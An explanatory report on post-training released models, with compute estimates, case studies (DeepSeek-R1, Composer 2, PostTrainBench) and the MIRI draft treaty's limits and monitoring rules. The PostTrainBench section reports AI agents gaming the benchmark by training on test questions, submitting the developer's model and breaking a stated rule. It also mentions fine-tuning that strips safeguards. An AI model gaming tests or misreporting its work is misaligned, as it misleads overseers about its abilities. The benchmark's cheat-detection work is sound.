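# Limits on post-training: released open-weight models and commercial fine-tuning services

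## What is post-training, and who can do it?

Post-training is any training that changes an AI model after its initial, large training run. AI companies use it to turn a program that only continues text into one that answers questions, writes software or refuses dangerous requests. Outsiders use it too. A law firm or a hospital can train an existing model further on its own kind of problem, usually for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to build.

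A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. Its adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, determine how it behaves. In pre-training, the first stage, a program feeds the model text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The leading models have upwards of a trillion weights and learn from tens of trillions of tokens, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). Post-training starts from the weights learned in pre-training and uses much smaller datasets. The starting model is called the base model, whether it has only been pre-trained or is already a finished product.

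Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model and retrain it. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers send it text through an API, which lets their software connect to it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, distinguish open-weight models from fully open-source ones, because many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data or much of the code. Outsiders then cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but they can still retrain it, which is what matters for limits on post-training.

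### Learning from examples, learning from scores

The simplest kind of post-training is supervised fine-tuning. Someone collects perhaps a few thousand questions, each paired with the answer they want the model to give. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make each token of those answers more probable. The arithmetic is the same as in pre-training, but the data are narrower. If another model, usually a stronger one, wrote the answers, the process is called distillation.

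Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no model answer to copy. It needs a grader, a program or a second model that scores whatever the first model produces. High-scoring answers then become more likely. One common recipe, group relative policy optimization, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, and researchers still use it in work such as *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026). Suppose the problem is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 20, for which the right answer is 210. One step goes like this:

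1. The model answers the problem eight times. It picks each token partly at random, so the answers differ. Say two of them end in 210 and six end in something else.
2. The grader gives each right answer a 1 and each wrong answer a 0. No human needs to look. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes such automatic checks for mathematics, which work by matching symbols or running code.
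3. The program compares each score with the group. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 0.43. Subtracting the average and dividing by the spread gives each right answer an "advantage" of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.
4. The program shifts the weights so that the tokens in the two right answers become more probable and the tokens in the six wrong ones less so, each in proportion to its advantage. A ceiling on the size of the update keeps one lucky batch from changing the model too much.

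The program then moves on to the next problem, though in practice it handles many at once. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question and graded them with a trained model. The paper also describes both supervised fine-tuning and RL with a single formula. In supervised fine-tuning, every token of the example has a weight of 1, while in RL the advantage determines whether the program makes a token more or less likely, and how strongly.

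If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. OpenAI's guide to its own service, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, warns customers that a model that never succeeds at a task cannot improve this way. This kind of RL therefore builds on things the base model can already do some of the time, so anyone who wants to use RL this way benefits greatly from a strong base model. Using the group average also saves compute, because it replaces the separate network that an older method had to train alongside the model to estimate the expected score. That network was typically about as large as the model itself.

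### Adapters

Even so, retraining every weight of a large model takes a lot of hardware. The program must store each weight's value, the direction in which to change it, and some running averages, often at higher precision than running the model requires. Thinking Machines Lab says this usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model.

An adapter avoids most of this. It is a small set of added weights that stores the result of fine-tuning while the base model stays as it was. The common method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, replaces each large grid of weights $W$ with

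$$W' = W + \gamma BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two thin grids, $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling number, and training changes only $B$ and $A$. Take a grid with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, which is the default in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer*, $B$ has 32 columns and $A$ has 32 rows. Together they hold about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. The hardware for training then needs to be only slightly larger than the hardware for running the model. Roughly speaking, whoever can run the model can train it.

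Such a small addition learns less than full training on large datasets, but for RL, Thinking Machines Lab found no loss compared with training all the weights, even at rank 1. Its explanation is that a grader that marks an answer right or wrong supplies only about one bit of information per answer. One of the company's experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, which gives at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on a model with 8 billion weights has 3 million adjustable numbers, more than enough to hold that information. The company has an interest in this result because it sells a fine-tuning service that trains adapters, but the claim is easy to test. *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide from Hugging Face, which runs the main public site for sharing weights, gives instructions for reproducing the experiments with free software.

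### Counting the compute

Regulators and researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP: single additions and multiplications. When a model reads a token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so 2 FLOP. Training needs a second pass, backward through the model, which costs twice as much: 2 FLOP per weight to trace the error back through the layers and 2 more to work out how the weight itself should change. That makes 6 FLOP per weight per token. (Adapter training skips the last 2 for the frozen weights, which is why it needs only about two-thirds as many operations per pass.) Hence the usual estimate,

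$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D,$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, works this out for a model with 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion tokens: 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion comes to about $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

The Commission gives the formula for dense models, which use every weight for every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each token. For these models, $P$ should be the number of active weights. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 30 billion weights but uses about 3 billion for each token, so counting all of them would make the estimate about ten times too high.

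An inspector who sees the chips but not the model can calculate the FLOP used by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Nvidia H100, which AI companies use in large numbers, peaks at 989 trillion FLOP per second, and its capacity serves as a common unit, the H100-equivalent. The Commission calculates that 370,000 chip-hours on H100s at half of peak speed amount to about $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

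Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token than the standard formula gives, because the model has to generate its answers before it can train on them. Generating a token requires only a forward pass, which takes about 2 FLOP per active weight, and training on it takes the usual 6. The total is about 8, a third more than the standard formula gives, and it is higher if the developer discards some answers. Generation also tends to use chips inefficiently because it produces text one token at a time, so its share of the chip-hours is usually larger than its share of the FLOP.

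Still, RL can take little compute. *DeepSeekMath* applied it to a model with 7 billion weights, using about 144,000 questions and 64 answers to each, with a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. If every answer reached the limit, one pass through all the questions would produce 9.4 billion tokens and take about $5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, excluding the grader and other overheads. That is less than 1% of the Commission's figure for pre-training a model roughly half the size.

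Regulators partly choose which compute a rule counts. For the largest models, the Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data, even data that is discarded, so a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count all 100. It does not count the compute used to train separate reward models, which are one kind of grader, or the parent model in distillation. A model distilled from a parent that took a great deal of compute can therefore have a low compute count.

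### Three ways to do it

Who holds the weights during and after post-training matters a great deal for limiting it. Three situations differ in who holds them.

| Situation | Who runs the training | Who holds the resulting weights | Whom a government could order to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person trains downloaded weights on their own or rented chips | That person | That person | That person, and the company renting out the chips if there is one |
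| A customer uses a service that trains an open-weight model | The service | The service, and the customer after downloading them | The service for new jobs; the customer for a model already downloaded |
| A customer uses a service that trains a closed model | The service | The service only | The service, both during training and later |

In the first situation, the original developer is no longer involved. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month, because nobody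 can reliably stop existing copies from running or spreading. Whoever trains the model can also remove its safeguards, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned for that purpose. Some researchers therefore work on tamper resistance, the degree to which a released model keeps its safeguards or its gaps in knowledge when others train it further. European guidance calls a person or firm that changes someone else's model a downstream modifier.

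A fine-tuning service trains a model to a customer's order on its own chips, so the customer doesn't need the hardware. Thinking Machines Lab's *Downloading Weights* explains that customers of Tinker, the company's service for open-weight models, can download the finished adapter. They can then merge it into the public base weights with code that Thinking Machines Lab also supplies. The result is an ordinary model that standard software can load and that no longer depends on the service. If a government orders the service to close a customer's account after that point, the customer can still use that model but can't train another one through the account.

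The third arrangement gives the customer much less. In OpenAI's version of reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT), which is RL sold as a service, the customer uploads tasks and defines a grader. OpenAI screens the data automatically, and its platform repeatedly samples outputs, scores them and updates the model. The customer uses the resulting model through OpenAI's API and never receives the weights. OpenAI could refuse the job, or switch off the resulting model a year later. By mid-2026 it had closed the platform to new users and was winding it down for all customers.

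### Why limits on compute come with limits on research

Most proposals to slow AI development start with large training runs because those need thousands of specialized chips, which are expensive and hard to hide. The most detailed treaty text of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that AI far beyond human ability could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), referred to here as the MIRI draft agreement, would cap the number of computing operations (FLOP) that anyone may use in a training run. It also contains research limits, which forbid or license work that would make general AI models more capable or cheaper to train.

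A cap on compute becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that the number of operations (FLOP) needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year as methods improve. After four years at that rate, a run needs about one-eightieth as many operations, and a cap that once held back dangerous models no longer does. Scher and colleagues worry even more about sudden jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brought about two years' worth of progress at once. They name better use of fine-tuning compute as one possible source of another jump.

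Released models complicate both caps on training and limits on research. A cap on new training does not cover the compute already spent on a model that anyone can download, and a small additional run builds on everything that model has learned. Research limits are easiest to enforce against a small group of specialists, and Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the relevant research. Post-training a released model with standard software takes much less skill than that research. A job that looks like a business adapting a chatbot may also be an experiment in making models more capable, and the chips would do much the same work in either case.

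Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, but they argue that preventing large modifications is still feasible. That would be enough only if the modifications worth preventing need a lot of compute.

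## How much can post-training add to a released model?

Post-training can add a great deal in some subjects, often for a small fraction of what the base model cost. In the best-documented large run, DeepSeek raised the share of competition mathematics problems that its model solved at the first attempt from 16% to 78%, using less than 4% of the chip-hours needed to train the base model. On a much smaller scale, AI agents working alone for ten hours with one rented chip have made small models several times better at a chosen test. The largest gains come in mathematics, programming and the use of software tools, where a program can check the answers. Gains are smaller in other subjects, and a model trained for one test may be no better at anything else.

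### Two large runs

Cursor, which sells an AI-assisted code editor, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 has about 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first continued pre-training the model on data that was mostly code. It then ran RL on a large set of programming tasks, in an environment that closely imitated the software its customers use.

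On CursorBench, Cursor's own test, Kimi K2.5 scores 36.0 and Composer 2 scores 61.3. That put Composer 2 between two of the strongest closed models of the time, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (58.2) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (63.9). CursorBench favors this method because its tasks come from Cursor's own engineers' sessions, and Cursor trains on similar work. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests whether models can fix reported bugs in real software, the gain may be close to zero. Composer 2 scores 73.7 and Moonshot reports 73.0 for Kimi K2.5, although Cursor got only 65.1 when it ran Kimi K2.5 in its own software.

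Continued pre-training can take a lot of compute, about $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP per trillion tokens for a model with 32 billion active weights, by the standard formula. In Cursor's experiments with a smaller model, versions that predicted code better before RL scored higher after an identical RL run, which suggests that continued pre-training also makes later RL more productive. "Post-training" can therefore mean anything from training a small adapter to a run that resembles pre-training except that it starts from a trained model.

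DeepSeek published far more about the cost of its older run, from early 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion per token. For the first, R1-Zero, DeepSeek used RL alone, with no examples to copy. At each of the run's 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in all. Simple rules graded the answers by comparing final answers with known results, running code against test cases and checking the format. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Using the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%.

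The run used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for 198 hours, or about 101,000 chip-hours. (The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but the same peak speed in this kind of arithmetic.) An inspector who assumed that the chips ran at half of peak speed would estimate $1.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Counting tokens gives a much lower estimate of $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, assuming 8 FLOP per active weight per token and about 210 billion tokens, which is what the model would have produced if every answer had run to the maximum length. Most answers were probably far shorter, so the true total is likely lower still, even with the overheads that this formula leaves out. A rule with a threshold of $10^{23}$ FLOP would therefore cover this run if the inspector estimated compute from chip-hours, but not from tokens.

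R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read. To make R1, the better-known model, DeepSeek went back to the same base model and alternated supervised fine-tuning with RL. This took another 41,000 chip-hours, plus 5,000 to produce the examples. The total for both models was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per hour. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, according to a DeepSeek figure quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026), so the post-training added about 5%. The $294,000 excludes staff and the earlier experiments on a smaller model. Someone who downloads the base model today doesn't have to pay for its training.

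### Ten hours on one chip

Almost anyone can rent a single chip, even though few people have 512. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests how much post-training can achieve with one chip when AI agents replace human engineers. The agents are language models that write and run code in a loop. Each agent gets a base model, a test on which to improve it, one H100 for ten hours and internet access, but no starter code, training data or advice on method. It may use any approach that doesn't involve training on the test questions, tampering with the scoring or submitting a different model.

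The base models are small, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights. Rank and colleagues used four of them and paired each with seven tests:

- AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and GSM8K (school arithmetic)
- GPQA (graduate-level science questions)
- HumanEval (short programming problems)
- BFCL (calling software functions with the right inputs)
- a creative-writing test and a health-advice test, which another language model scores.

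Each pair of model and benchmark is a separate job, so a full evaluation has 28. In one job, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B at HumanEval. It first tested the base model, which solved none of 20 problems. It then found a dataset of programming exercises online, wrote a training script that used an adapter, and filtered out anything that resembled the test. Training on all 203,000 examples was too slow and timed out after nearly six hours. The agent cut the set to 20,000 examples and fixed a missing file that kept the model from loading, and the model then scored 28.7%. A last round with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%, after nine hours and twenty minutes. Using Opus 4.5 cost $4.62.

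Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, so an H100 running at its peak of 989 trillion operations per second would perform $3.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. Training software might achieve 30% of peak, which gives about $10^{19}$ FLOP, enough to train a model with 4 billion weights on some 400 million tokens. The European Commission's worked example of pre-training a model of about the same size uses 7,500 times as much compute. Rank and colleagues put the chip rental at no more than about $30 per job.

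In March 2026 the best agent, Opus 4.6, raised the average score of four base models from 7.5% to 23.2%. The official versions of these models, which their developers post-trained with far more compute, average 51.1%. The 23.2% overstates how much the models learned, because base models often fail these tests by writing the answer in the wrong form. A prompt with a few worked examples brings them to 18.1% without any training. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach around 30% fairly easily just by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. Much of the improvement also came from a single test, function calling, where Opus 4.6 raised the score from 1.5% to 75.9%. On AIME, the score rose from 1.7% to 5.0%.

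Even so, agents beat the developers in three cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, against 67% for Google's own version. The agent also trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, against 84% for the developer's version. On GPQA, the agent-trained Gemma-3-4B scored slightly higher than Google's, at 33% against 31%. The agent had to train for only one task, while Google was trying to make a model that is good at many.

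Some agents cheated. Rank and colleagues had a language model inspect each run's code and data, and they gave any flagged run the untrained base model's score. In one later batch, the inspecting model raised 23 flags against five agents. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times in its training data. Opus 4.6, the top scorer, was flagged 12 times in 84 runs, and in one run it copied test problems and renamed the functions in them. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted in one run that the rules forbade generating training data through OpenAI's API, then did it anyway four and a half hours later, probably because the rule was no longer in the text it could read. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no flags. The 89% on function calling should be treated with some caution, because the inspecting model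 can make mistakes and GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on that test's questions in at least one run with each of three of the four base models.

### From March to November

Agents improved quickly after that. *ANDES* (June 2026) describes a tool that helps an agent generate its own training data. With this tool, the open-weight model GLM-4.7 scored 33.4% as an agent, compared with 7.5% in March, which was no better than the base models scored without further training.

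In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 39.0% with GLM-5.2, another open-weight model. In an ordinary coding agent, GLM-5.2 scored 31.7% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.2%. TrainExplorer uses several agents. One picks promising methods from a library of more than 300 research papers, and the others then change one part of the training at a time to see which change helps. In a test on the smallest model, removing the planning step lowered the score by 5 points. Most agents settle on supervised fine-tuning and keep adjusting it, but TrainExplorer changed its data source or training objective in 37.5% of successive runs, compared with 9.5% for the ordinary agent.

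Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Prime*, instead trained the agent itself. They collected 350 complete records of agents training models and kept only those that passed the checks for cheating and in which the trained model closed more than half the gap between the base model and its official version. They marked individual decisions in these records, such as which data to use, as good or bad, and fine-tuned GLM-5.3 to imitate only the good ones. Its score as an agent rose from 36.6 to 48.2, compared with 45.6 when it was trained to imitate the whole records. Some of the records contained material related to HumanEval, so the result on that test deserves less weight.

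Zheng and colleagues used version 1.2 of the benchmark, which leaves out function calling, and trained only one base model, Qwen3-4B, so their scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. It is fairer to compare how much of the gap between the base model and the official version each agent closes. The benchmark weights each test in inverse proportion to the gap on that test, so the share of the overall gap closed is the average of the shares closed on each test.

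| Date and agent | Base model | After the agent's training | Official version | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026, Opus 4.6 | 7.5 | 23.2 | 51.1 | 36% |
| June 2026, GLM-4.7 with ANDES | 7.5 | 33.4 | 51.1 | 59% |
| November 2026, GLM-5.2 with TrainExplorer | 7.5 | 39.0 | 51.1 | 72% |
| November 2026, version 1.2, GLM-5.3 | 15.5 | 36.6 | 61.2 | 46% |
| November 2026, version 1.2, GLM-5.3 trained on RSI-Prime | 15.5 | 48.2 | 61.2 | 72% |
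| November 2026, version 1.2, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | 15.5 | 53.7 | 61.2 | 83% |

Even without function calling, the easiest test to improve, the share rises from 27% for Opus 4.6 in March to 66% for TrainExplorer. Most of the remaining gap is in hard mathematics. Fable 5.1's models beat the official Qwen3-4B at writing, health advice and programming, but they solve only 25% of the AIME problems, compared with 53% for the official model.

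The agent doesn't have to be a huge model either. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) fine-tuned an open-weight model with about 35 billion weights on records of this kind. The fine-tuned model scored 29.95 on the original benchmark, slightly above GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2. On a lighter version of the benchmark, the model's score rose from 5.8 to 53.3 after fine-tuning. People who lack the skill to post-train a model can increasingly download a program that can do it for them.

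All these experiments used small models, and *TrainExplorer* lists larger ones as an open question. Training Kimi K2.5, which has 32 billion active weights, on the same 400 million tokens would still take little compute, about $8 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. But it would take much more memory, because all trillion weights have to fit on the chips at once, which requires at least one server rather than a single chip.

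### What the runs cost

The table compares these runs. Dashes mark missing figures. The costs cover only the chips, priced at rental rates of $2 to $3 per hour. The FLOP figures for DeepSeek are based on the token count above, and the one for R1 assumes that the chips worked at the same speed as for R1-Zero.

| Run | Base model | Method | Chips and time | FLOP (estimate) | Cost | Scores before and after |
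|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 (2026) | Kimi K2.5, 1.04 trillion weights | Continued pre-training, then RL | Nvidia B300s | – | – | CursorBench 36.0 → 61.3; Terminal-Bench 47.3 → 61.7 |
| GLM-5.3 trained on RSI-Prime (2026) | GLM-5.3 | Supervised fine-tuning on 350 records | – | – | – | PostTrainBench 1.2, as the agent: 36.6 → 48.2 |
| TrainExplorer (2026) | Four models, 1.7 to 4 billion weights | The agents' choice, including supervised fine-tuning and RL | One chip, up to 10 hours for each of 28 jobs | about $10^{19}$ per job | up to $30 per job | PostTrainBench 7.5 → 39.0 |
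| Opus 4.5 as agent (2026) | Gemma-3-4B | Supervised fine-tuning with an adapter | One H100, 9 hours 20 minutes | about $10^{19}$ | about $25 | HumanEval 0% → 37.3% |
| R1-Zero (2025) | DeepSeek-V3-Base, 671 billion weights | RL | 512 H800s, 198 hours | up to $6 \times 10^{22}$ | $202,000 | AIME 2024 15.6% → 77.9% |
| R1 (2025) | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Supervised fine-tuning and RL in turn | 512 H800s, 80 hours, plus 5,000 chip-hours for data | up to $3 \times 10^{22}$ | $92,000 | AIME 2024 39.2% (DeepSeek-V3) → 79.8% |

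Projects that a university group or a small company could afford fall between the one-chip jobs and DeepSeek's. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes two reasoning models for Cantonese, with 8 and 30 billion weights. The first round of RL took 11 chip-hours for the smaller model and 33 for the larger, and the second round took far more. RL as a whole took 1,697 chip-hours, five times as many as all the other training combined, and failed attempts took another 775. In the second round, the chips spent more than 80% of the time generating answers, and a few answers that ran to the length limit held up all the rest. Checking the answers took almost no time, about eleven seconds in total in the first round.

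RL takes more compute per attempt when the task is a long chain of actions. *Glasseek* (2026) trained a model with 9 billion weights to carry out extended searches. Supervised fine-tuning took 240 chip-hours, and RL took 1,536 for only 12,800 attempts, or about seven minutes of chip time each. R1-Zero needed just over one minute per answer, even though it has more than 70 times as many weights. This is probably because a search involves many steps, each of which has to wait for the one before. At $2.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the whole project would cost about $5,000. If the most valuable future gains come from RL on tasks that take hours, they will need more compute than the short mathematics problems of 2025 did, which would make them somewhat easier to limit.

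### Distillation

The cheapest way to get a large gain is usually distillation, in which a strong model (the teacher) answers many questions, developers discard the bad answers, and a weaker model (the student) trains on the rest.

Training on a teacher model's text takes little compute because the student gets much more guidance than in reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the student may write thousands of tokens and get back a single score, and it first has to come across a good answer by itself. The teacher's text supplies a target for every token, including the intermediate reasoning steps. The chips also spend no training time generating text.

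DeepSeek used R1 to put together about 800,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, roughly half of them in mathematics and a quarter in programming. It then fine-tuned six open-weight models on them, from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, and released the results. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the fine-tuned models reason better than the instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

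The examples total 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times. For the student with 32 billion weights, that takes about $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. On H100s at 40% of peak speed, this would take 1,200 to 1,800 chip-hours and cost roughly $3,000 to $5,000. The smallest student would cost less than $250 to train. Producing the examples took DeepSeek 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000, and the same examples can train any number of students.

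The teacher can itself be an open-weight model, in which case no company can refuse its use. In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, an open-weight model that it had built from scratch. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, the final phase of Inkling's training used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5. Whatever this data added to Inkling's abilities, a limit on retraining Kimi K2.5 would not cover Thinking Machines Lab's work, because the lab used the model's output. The limit would cover Cursor's work on Composer 2, which used Kimi K2.5's weights.

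A model trained by distillation alone is unlikely to do better than its teacher, because it only learns to imitate the teacher. DeepSeek argues that examples written by people impose a similar limit, and gives this as a reason for training R1-Zero without any. Distillation can therefore give a model abilities that another model already has, but a developer who wants to surpass the best available teacher needs another method, such as RL.

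### Where the gains stop

RL cannot teach a model a task at which the model never succeeds, as OpenAI warns its customers. Training a weak model on hard problems also takes a lot of compute, because the model rarely solves them. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and writes 16 answers, the chance that at least one is right is $1 - 0.99^{16}$, or about 15%. In the other 85% of cases it learns nothing from the problem. Writing 64 answers raises the chance to 47% but takes four times as much compute. At a success rate of 0.1%, 16 answers give a chance of only 1.6%.

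A developer can get around this limit by starting with easier problems, or by first fine-tuning the model on a few good solutions so that it succeeds at least occasionally, and then switching to RL. Distillation avoids the limit altogether, because the student doesn't have to succeed before it can learn. So the zero-success rule describes what RL can do with a model in its current state, but it is weak evidence that an ability is out of reach for someone with a good teacher.

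The grader is a harder constraint to overcome. OpenAI advises customers to use RFT for tasks on which qualified experts, working independently, would agree, and to make the tasks hard to get right by guessing. Where no simple rule could judge R1's answers, DeepSeek trained a second model to score how helpful they were. It found that when it trained R1 on these scores for too long, the scores kept rising while R1's performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used such scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of RL.

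DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are finished assistants built on the same base model. R1's post-training made it much better than V3 at working things out but added little to what it knew. R1 solves twice as many AIME problems and scores 65.9% against V3's 36.2% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, R1 scores only slightly higher, at 90.8% against 88.5%. It does worse on a test of short factual questions in Chinese, with 63.7% against 68.0%, and is also slightly worse at following precise instructions.

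It is less clear how far a narrow gain carries over to other tasks. PostTrainBench scores each model only on the test the agent was training it for, so it doesn't measure what the model lost elsewhere. Rank and colleagues describe a model trained for ten hours on function calling as more specialized and less general, and they don't conclude that agents can reproduce a developer's whole post-training process. A loss of generality would matter little to someone who wants one dangerous skill, but it matters a good deal to whether cheap post-training can advance general AI.

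Researchers also disagree about what RL does to a model. Some argue that it mostly makes the model more likely to give good answers it could already produce. If so, the model's best result out of many attempts should hardly improve. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* found that both the average and the best result rose during training, which suggests that RL can also add new abilities. A rule based on measured performance does not need to settle this question, because a model whose first-attempt success rate rises from 16% to 78% has become far more useful either way.

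## How would a treaty limit further training of released models?

The MIRI draft agreement would let people keep using and adapting models that are already public, but it would ban any further training run that uses more than $10^{23}$ FLOP. No other detailed proposal for halting or capping AI development sets a numerical limit on such training. The ban would be hard to enforce because, on the assumptions that Scher and colleagues use, 16 H100 chips, the most that anyone could keep unmonitored, can perform $10^{23}$ FLOP in about 73 days. The same chips would need two years to reach the limit for a new model.

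### The rules

The agreement would bind a coalition of countries led by the United States and China, and a technical body would manage the details. Three thresholds would determine how the agreement treats a training run.

| Size of the run (FLOP) | Training a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ | No report | No report |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{23}$ | Report and approval | Report and approval |
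| $10^{23}$ to $10^{24}$ | Report and approval | Ban |
| Above $10^{24}$ | Ban | Ban |

Before a run above $10^{22}$ FLOP, the developer's government must give the technical body all the training code, access to all the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse or demand changes. The run may use only methods on an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training, test the result and order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying.

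It can also make exceptions for work such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above $10^{24}$ FLOP. A hospital that wanted to retrain a released model at large scale might get permission this way, although the clause on exceptions refers only to the $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP thresholds.

The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters, including fine-tuning, RL and even large searches over training settings. Post-training is any run after a model's pre-training, and Scher and colleagues add that all training of a model created before the agreement counts as post-training. AI developers usually use the term more narrowly. Cursor, for example, continued the pre-training of Kimi K2.5 before it began RL, and the draft would count both stages as post-training. Without this broader definition, a developer could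 resume pre-training a released model and claim the limit for new models, which is ten times as high.

Separate rules for hardware would require any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. Chips would count as a cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if someone has networked them to work on the same job. Owners could keep smaller sets of chips unmonitored, as long as they don't combine them into a larger cluster, move them between sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for banned training.

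MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) tightened one of these rules by extending monitoring to clusters with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The change is meant to make it harder to train one model across many small clusters, but it also affects anyone with newer chips. Nvidia's H200 calculates as fast as the H100 but has 141 GB of memory instead of 80, so an owner could keep only nine of them unmonitored under this limit. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, published a month later in May 2026, keeps the original three FLOP thresholds and 16-chip limit but omits the new memory limit.

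### The reasons for the numbers

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Since nobody can stop people from using the published models, the draft limits only how far anyone may improve them.

Limiting further training of released models only makes sense if those models are safe enough for anyone to run. Scher and colleagues write that if someone trained a model that could do catastrophic harm merely by running, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would take more invasive measures. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists the release of catastrophically dangerous models among the events that could leave governments unable to restrain AI development at all. MIRI judged in 2025 that existing models were not yet dangerous in this sense, but developers have released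 much stronger ones since, so governments signing an agreement today would first have to reassess whether released models are safe enough.

MIRI would rather limit what models can do than how much compute they take, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and finding out afterwards may be too late. Developers can estimate compute in advance. The limit for new models is $10^{24}$ FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calls this a gamble, because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. The monitoring threshold of $10^{22}$ FLOP is high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident.

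Scher and colleagues give much less explanation for the $10^{23}$ limit. They explain why large modifications need a limit, but not why it should be a tenth of the limit for new models rather than, say, a hundredth. One possible justification is that post-training normally takes a small share of the total compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) plots three older families of fine-tuned models, and in all of them fine-tuning took less than 10% as much compute as the original training. But this describes what developers used to do and is weak evidence about what is safe. For example, DeepSeek's large gains in mathematics took only about 5% as many chip-hours as training the base model.

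MIRI also gave little weight to whether anyone could monitor these limits. It acknowledges that higher thresholds would be easier to check, since a run on 100,000 chips is far more noticeable than a run on 1,000, and that the 16-chip limit "probably isn't reliably monitorable". A reader of MIRI's post on the forum LessWrong objected that what governments can enforce should be a central consideration, an objection that applies most strongly to post-training.

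### Ten weeks on sixteen chips

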